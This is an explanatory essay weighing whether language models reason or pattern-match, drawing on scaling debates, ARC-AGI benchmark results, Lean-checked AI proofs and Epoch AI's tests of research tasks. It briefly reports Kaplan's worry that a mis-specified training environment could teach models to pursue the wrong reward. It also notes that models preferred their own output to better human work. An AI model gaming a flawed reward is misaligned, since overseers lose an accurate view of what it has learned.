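The computer scientist Joar Skalse gave several arguments against "strong scaling" in 2023. He accepts that a network with good general reasoning would predict text well, but thinks there are probably many other ways to do so. With enough data, a huge collection of shallow heuristics might also predict text well. The important questions are how a system handles situations unlike its training data and how much data it needs to learn to handle them. Skalse also doubts that gradient descent produces thoughts with parts that can be recombined, or anything like a program with variables.

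One objection is that the same argument might also prove that people can't think, since a brain is a finite network too, and its connection strengths don't look any more like symbols than a matrix of weights does. Skalse answers that a laptop is also finite, but it makes more sense to describe it as a general-purpose computer than as a fixed circuit. What matters is how the parts connect, and the brain probably doesn't get its connections by gradient descent.

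Later experiments have weakened one half of Skalse's case and strengthened the other. Gradient descent produced the heads that track roles in Llama 3, so it can produce something close to variables. But Li and Webb's networks also reached high accuracy without roles when their data was less varied, as Skalse's argument about multiple solutions would predict.

Another dispute is about networks that still do surprisingly well after training on text with scrambled word order. Skalse sees this as a sign that they process language very differently from people. A critic replied that such a network still has to learn to add and subtract, because when it sees "= 32 44 +" and has to guess the missing number, it should favour 76, 12 and −12. Both can be right. Skalse's point counts against claim B, and the critic's helps to defend claim C.

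Several prominent researchers have rejected the view that scale alone is enough, without rejecting neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people then knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that models generalise much worse than people. The losses of 2026 show that pretraining could still be improved. But if Kaplan is right about where the improvements came from, they fit Sutskever's description of an age of research fairly well.

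Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, argued throughout 2025 that enlarging language models would not lead to human-level AI. He thinks text leaves out most of what animals learn about the physical world by watching and acting in it. Gwern's essay on catapulting offers some evidence against this. Adding images and other kinds of data hasn't much changed the exponents of scaling laws, and training on robotics data has not transferred to other tasks, while language models have helped robots a lot.

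François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He argued in 2025 that years of scaling up pretraining had barely raised models' scores on his puzzles, and that real progress began when models could adapt to each problem at run time. His objection applies to scale alone, so AI systems that combine scale with something else could still avoid it.

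Even Gwern now doubts that the present training regime leads to human-like flexibility. In the essay on catapulting, Gwern asks why networks need so much more data than people, and why tiny changes to an image can still fool them. Gwern proposes training a network with many more parameters than its task seems to need, on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with a very high learning rate. The large steps would push the network out of solutions that depend on memorised details until it reaches one that generalises widely. The network would perform badly until near the end of training and remember little of its data.

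Gwern suggests testing this with models of several trillion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic and classifying small images, but rates the proposal "unlikely". The proposal would still need enormous scale, so it disputes only how scale should be used.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter has changed his view more than most. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as what the world record was for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 answered with a time in hours and minutes. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

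By the middle of 2023 he was telling an interviewer how traumatic it was when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had come to expect that machines would soon eclipse people. He was especially puzzled that a network whose signals travel only forwards could write so well, because he had long believed that thinking depends on feedback loops. (A language model does have one loop, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.)

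He changed his estimate of what machines could do because of their performance, not because anyone had shown that they make analogies as people do. He still didn't admire their prose, and that July he published a scathing response in *The Atlantic* to an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice. His new view is therefore evidence of how impressive the models had become to a long-standing sceptic, but it adds little to the case that analogy explains their performance.

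### What each view would have engineers build

Someone who believes claim C in its strict form should spend money on chips and text without changing the method. The difficulty is the supply of text. Patel and Han point out that nobody is generating another internet, and that filtering a fixed amount of data has limited benefits. Text written by models may make up for the shortage, but they didn't test this.

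A follower of Sutton would invest in experience instead, by building many environments where a model can act and find out whether it succeeded. Companies already do this on a large scale. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of such environments, and that Kaplan worries that if one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training will amplify the mistake. Kaplan also reports preliminary evidence that models with stronger pretraining behave better after later training, which is a reason not to replace prediction entirely with practice.

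LeCun proposes training networks on video to predict what happens next in an abstract description of a scene, rather than every pixel. Someone who took claim B literally might instead add a larger memory to match against. Experiments with Engram support a moderate version of that design, in which most of the network is still used for computation rather than memory.

Chollet favours systems that search for a short program to solve each new problem, with a neural network suggesting where to look. The network's suggestions serve as intuition, and the resulting program is an explicit rule. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, divided the work in a related way. A language model suggested additions to a geometric diagram, and a symbolic program deduced what followed from them.

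The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on a looser partnership of this kind, with Claude finding steps and a symbolic program checking them. Such hybrids seem compatible with Sutton's lesson, even though people design the symbolic part by hand. A proof checker contains rules of logic but no advice about prime numbers, so it doesn't limit what the network can discover. A hand-written encyclopedia of mathematical strategy would be much more likely to repeat the chess programmers' mistake.

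## How AI performs on problems unlike its training data

A neural network that only matches new problems against stored ones should fail when no stored problem is close, while one that reasons should sometimes still succeed by working out a rule that fits the new problem and applying it. Both should succeed on familiar problems, so only unfamiliar ones can distinguish them, and it is hard to tell which problems are unfamiliar to a network.

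### What makes a problem unfamiliar

A problem can differ from a model's training data in its wording, in the method it needs, or in the idea behind the method. The multiplication 48,217 × 90,653 has probably never appeared on the internet, but many other long multiplications have, so only the digits are new. Problems with new wording are easy to produce, but solving them proves little about whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. Solving one that needs a new idea would prove a lot, but confirming that the idea was new would require searching trillions of tokens for the same idea in other words. Outsiders usually can't do this search because companies rarely publish their training data.

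A geometric definition doesn't work either. Suppose we call an item familiar if its value on every feature lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data. With n training examples and d features that vary independently,

chance that a new item is familiar = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))ᵈ

If a model has trained on 1,000 examples with 10 independent features, the chance that every feature of a new example falls within the range seen in training is 98 percent. With 10,000 features, as in a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, it is about two in a billion. Real pixels aren't independent, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found much the same with real images in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), using a stricter definition of what falls within the training data. By that standard, a network that recognises a new photograph of a cat has gone beyond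 its training data, so the standard can't show whether the network is matching examples or applying rules.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the best-known tests of novelty, compares programs instead. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), two puzzle games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. If each game needs 200 lines on its own, a 200-line program that solves both would mean they are probably too alike. This comes closer to measuring the novelty that matters, because games that look different may need the same method. But it only compares the games with each other, and nobody can compare them this way with everything a model has trained on.

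### Early failures and the replies

Two papers by researchers at Apple became the standard evidence that language models don't reason. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote school maths problems with different names and numbers. All the models they tested did worse when the numbers changed. The researchers then added irrelevant facts to the problems, which lowered scores by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

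Matching explains the kiwi error well, since pupils are usually meant to subtract the five items when a school problem mentions that five are different. Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of the drops in accuracy after the numbers were changed could be due to chance, and that some of the new sums were harder. Mirzadeh's group also didn't test people. In a French experiment around 1980, researchers told children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was, and 76 of 97 children calculated an age. The kiwi result may therefore show that models use matching, but not that they differ from people.

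*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could move five discs, which takes at least 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspected that larger river crossings were rare in its training data.

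Alex Lawsen replied that some of the river crossings had no solution, and that a tower of 15 discs needs 32,767 moves, too many to fit in an answer. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one. His reply explains the failures on the tallest towers well, but it doesn't explain the failure on the 11-move crossing, which has a solution.

### Puzzles designed to be new

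Each puzzle in Chollet's original ARC set, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. This requires only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be inside one another. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the aim is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of the tasks. A person takes about 30 seconds to solve one of the original puzzles and about five minutes to solve one from the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

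In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and a forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited this as evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent.

The foundation thinks part of such rises comes from matching at a higher level. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, the model has practised something close to most of the private puzzles. Gemini 3, Google's model, hinted at this kind of exposure in its reasoning. ARC stores colours as numbers, and the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of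 relentless AI optimization* takes a similar view of the whole ARC series.

Much smaller systems have also solved a fair number of the puzzles while storing almost nothing. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the examples, and it scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Neither system had any internet text to match against, so some of the puzzles can be solved without a huge store of patterns. These results don't show that the best scores can be reached the same way.

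### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning, so they have to find out what each key does, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

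A completed level earns a score based on the number of actions taken:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25 percent for that level. The official test stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so completing a level normally earns at least (1/5)² = 4 percent. A total below 1 percent therefore means a model completed very few levels. In March the best result was 0.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6.

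People do better than the models, but "humans can solve 100 percent" means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation used that threshold to decide which games to keep. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each participant had one attempt and got the same information as the models.

The failures that spring looked very much like bad matching. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study by ARC Prize staff, covers 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The models kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout because the two looked a little alike, and wasted its actions testing the wrong ideas. In Gentner's terms, the models were relying on mere appearance. Opus 4.7 finished the first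 level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It never recovered in the next level, which required pushing things into place.

Six months later, the scores were completely different. These are percentages on the private games that ARC Prize uses for testing commercial models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
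| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent.

The model has the same weights in both setups, so the gap in results must come from its keeping what it has worked out about the current game, not from a larger store of trained patterns. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI had already noticed this in July. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

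The way GPT-6 Astra played also favours the reasoning account. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand of its own, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving guards. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what actually happened. On the adapted setup, it took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. (It was still expensive. The most accurate run cost about $340 a game, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.)

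In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56 percent on a public leaderboard with a much smaller model. The system tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. Its weights don't change in response to the test games.

A defender of matching can reply that companies had half a year to train their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation tries to exclude systems built for its test, but it can't see what a commercial model trained on. Matching could also have suggested the maze program, since many such programs are online. But Astra had to play the game to map this maze and discover that one key rotates an object. So training may have made Astra good at investigating small games without giving it the answers. All the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so it's unclear how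 far that skill extends.

A high score also doesn't mean that models solve the puzzles as people do. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a study which found that different ARC puzzles are hard for people and for AI systems. The study tested earlier systems, but if the pattern holds for the new ones, it counts against claim B even where human and AI scores are equal.

### New proofs in mathematics

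A famous unsolved problem is unlike the training data in one definite way, since the data doesn't contain its solution. One such problem is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. This would limit how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit applies to much larger numbers.

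Levent Alpöge and Claude both worked on the proof, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) likewise credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

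*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge released the claimed proof not as an ordinary paper but only as source code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A successful check is only as good as the statement being checked. Shortly before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions for any such proof:

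- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Torres describes how people then checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon compiled the code, and others did the same with independent versions of Lean. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Lean's shared library. The Lean community certified the proof a day after its release.

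These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain the proof. Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Experts can therefore say only roughly what is new in the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terence Tao, on a first look, saw in it much of the Langlands program, a large web of connections between number theory and other fields.

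In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. Suppose everyone at a party has to wear one of many colours, and each rule links two people, such as "Bob's colour is two places after Ann's on the colour wheel". If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by picking a colour for Ann, following the rules from person to person, and trying another colour for her if they clash. But if only 99 percent can hold, one bad rule can make every colour chosen after it wrong. The conjecture, now a theorem, states that with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where 99 percent of the rules can hold from those where only 1 percent can. A fast method for telling them apart would therefore also solve a huge class of problems that almost everyone believes have no fast solution. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes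 Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

People seem to have contributed less to OpenAI's proofs than to Alpöge's. According to the Quanta report that Torres cites, most of the 377 results in the October release came from a single prompt. (Häggström counts 722 manuscripts.)

Matching can explain much of this. A proof may consist of thousands of familiar steps in an order nobody has tried. If a model suggests many steps and a checker rejects the bad ones, the model doesn't have to be reliable. With enough open problems to choose from, some will also have solutions close to known ones. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's answer to this last point, which is that the Riemann hypothesis wasn't chosen afterwards for suiting a machine, because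 it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

The reasoning account better explains how the steps fit together. A checker can reject a bad step but doesn't identify which lemma will be useful a million lines later. Moshkovitz's judgement is also more direct evidence than any score, because a pure matcher shouldn't produce a completely new construction. The construction may still be analogous to something in a distant field, as Rutherford's atom was, but then the model would have mapped relations between unlike domains, which people find the hardest part of analogy. Neither proof supports claim C in its strict form, because both depended on much more than predicting text.

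Proof checkers also affect how widely the result generalises. AI can be a useful critic even without a formal proof. Readers using AI models found problems in a 940-page human-written draft on the Riemann hypothesis within about eight hours of its release. But translating ordinary mathematics into a form a checker can read is risky. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, about fluid flow, did not match the written proof.

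### Work without an answer key

Most work can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

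The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than their average scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

We would expect a system that only retrieves the closest stored approach to reuse ideas. Someone who thinks models reason can point out that they reason well about mathematics, but then has to explain why they do less well at research. One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a signal that an attempt succeeded, and no program can automatically tell whether a research question was worth asking. On this view, the models are short of judgement rather than reasoning, which fits their preference for their own work. Epoch AI's study can't show which explanation is right, because it covers only one organisation's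 work and experienced researchers reuse ideas too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed about AI than they are, divides tasks in a similar way. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test". In the spring, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had said that automation works where a model already has enough knowledge of the field and can get exact feedback. The paper describes the first condition as odd, on the view that people's ability to reason doesn't depend on knowing the field. But Chase and Simon found that a chess master's advantage depended heavily on familiar positions, which suggests that human reasoning depends on knowledge of the field more than the paper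 allows.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will cover open-ended problems. Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027 and will require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

Several experiments could do better than arguing about individual successes. For each one, the matching account and the reasoning account can both name a result that would embarrass them:

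| Test | Would count against matching | Would count against reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with a nearest-neighbour program | The model succeeds where the nearest stored case gives a wrong answer | The program does about as well as the model |
| Trace answers to training documents | The documents that matter teach a general method | They contain the same solution, and the model fails without them |
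| Change the surface of a problem | Scores stay the same | Scores collapse |
| Scale up one fixed method | The gap between near and distant problems closes | Only near problems improve |
| Train on knowledge up to 1911 | The model derives general relativity | The model knows the physics of 1911 but can't extend it at all |

A nearest-neighbour program finds the stored problem most similar to the new one and reuses its answer. Researchers have to choose the measure of similarity beforehand, and they can't take it from the model they are testing, because a learned measure may already contain the reasoning. Partial versions of this test exist. Infini-gram's exact matching predicted the next token correctly in nearly half of cases, which is evidence against the view that ordinary prose requires much reasoning. The question about violins and trombones points the other way, because the model answered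 correctly until it was given the retrieved neighbours. Nobody seems to have published a nearest-neighbour score for ARC-AGI-3, where it would be most useful.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced two language models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple maths problems they rarely did, and the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of one type, often by showing the method as a formula or as code. This is good evidence that the models weren't retrieving stored answers to the maths problems. They may still have retrieved stored methods, though they would have had to apply them to new numbers. A stronger test would be to remove the influential documents and retrain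 the model, which is expensive for a large one.

Changing how a problem looks has affected older and newer models differently. GPT-4 did badly with a scrambled alphabet, while GPT-5.4's performance barely changed. ARC-AGI-3 would allow a harder version of this test. Experimenters could take a game that a model has solved and redraw it to look like Breakout, keeping the rules the same. They could also keep the pictures and change the rules. A model that works out the rules should handle the first change and detect the second, while a model that relies on appearance should fail both tests.

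The test of a fixed method bears mainly on claim C. Researchers would train a series of models that differ only in scale and give each of them problems at several distances from the training data. Chollet's argument that pretraining barely raised ARC scores relies on a rough version of this test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, even the latest models did poorly on the original ARC puzzles unless they could reason at run time. That counts against scale alone, but it isn't a clean experiment, because companies also changed their data and methods over the years. The leading models of 2026 are even weaker evidence about the effect of scale, because their developers changed nearly everything at once.

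Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). The training data could not contain a hidden copy of the finished theory, because it did not exist yet. The data would contain some of the parts, including the curved geometry Einstein later used and his early papers on gravity and acceleration. The experimenters would also have to avoid giving hints, which is difficult for people who know the answer.

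Nobody seems to have run this test at full scale. In December 2025, Göttlich and colleagues announced a related project with language models trained only on historical text, one of them on text up to 1913. The models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 80 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of what Llama 3.1 received. If a model that size failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too small and trained on too little text. Even a much larger model's failure would be weak evidence, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same facts and didn't find the theory either. A fairer test would use many smaller discoveries from different years and compare how often the model and the scientists of the time made them.
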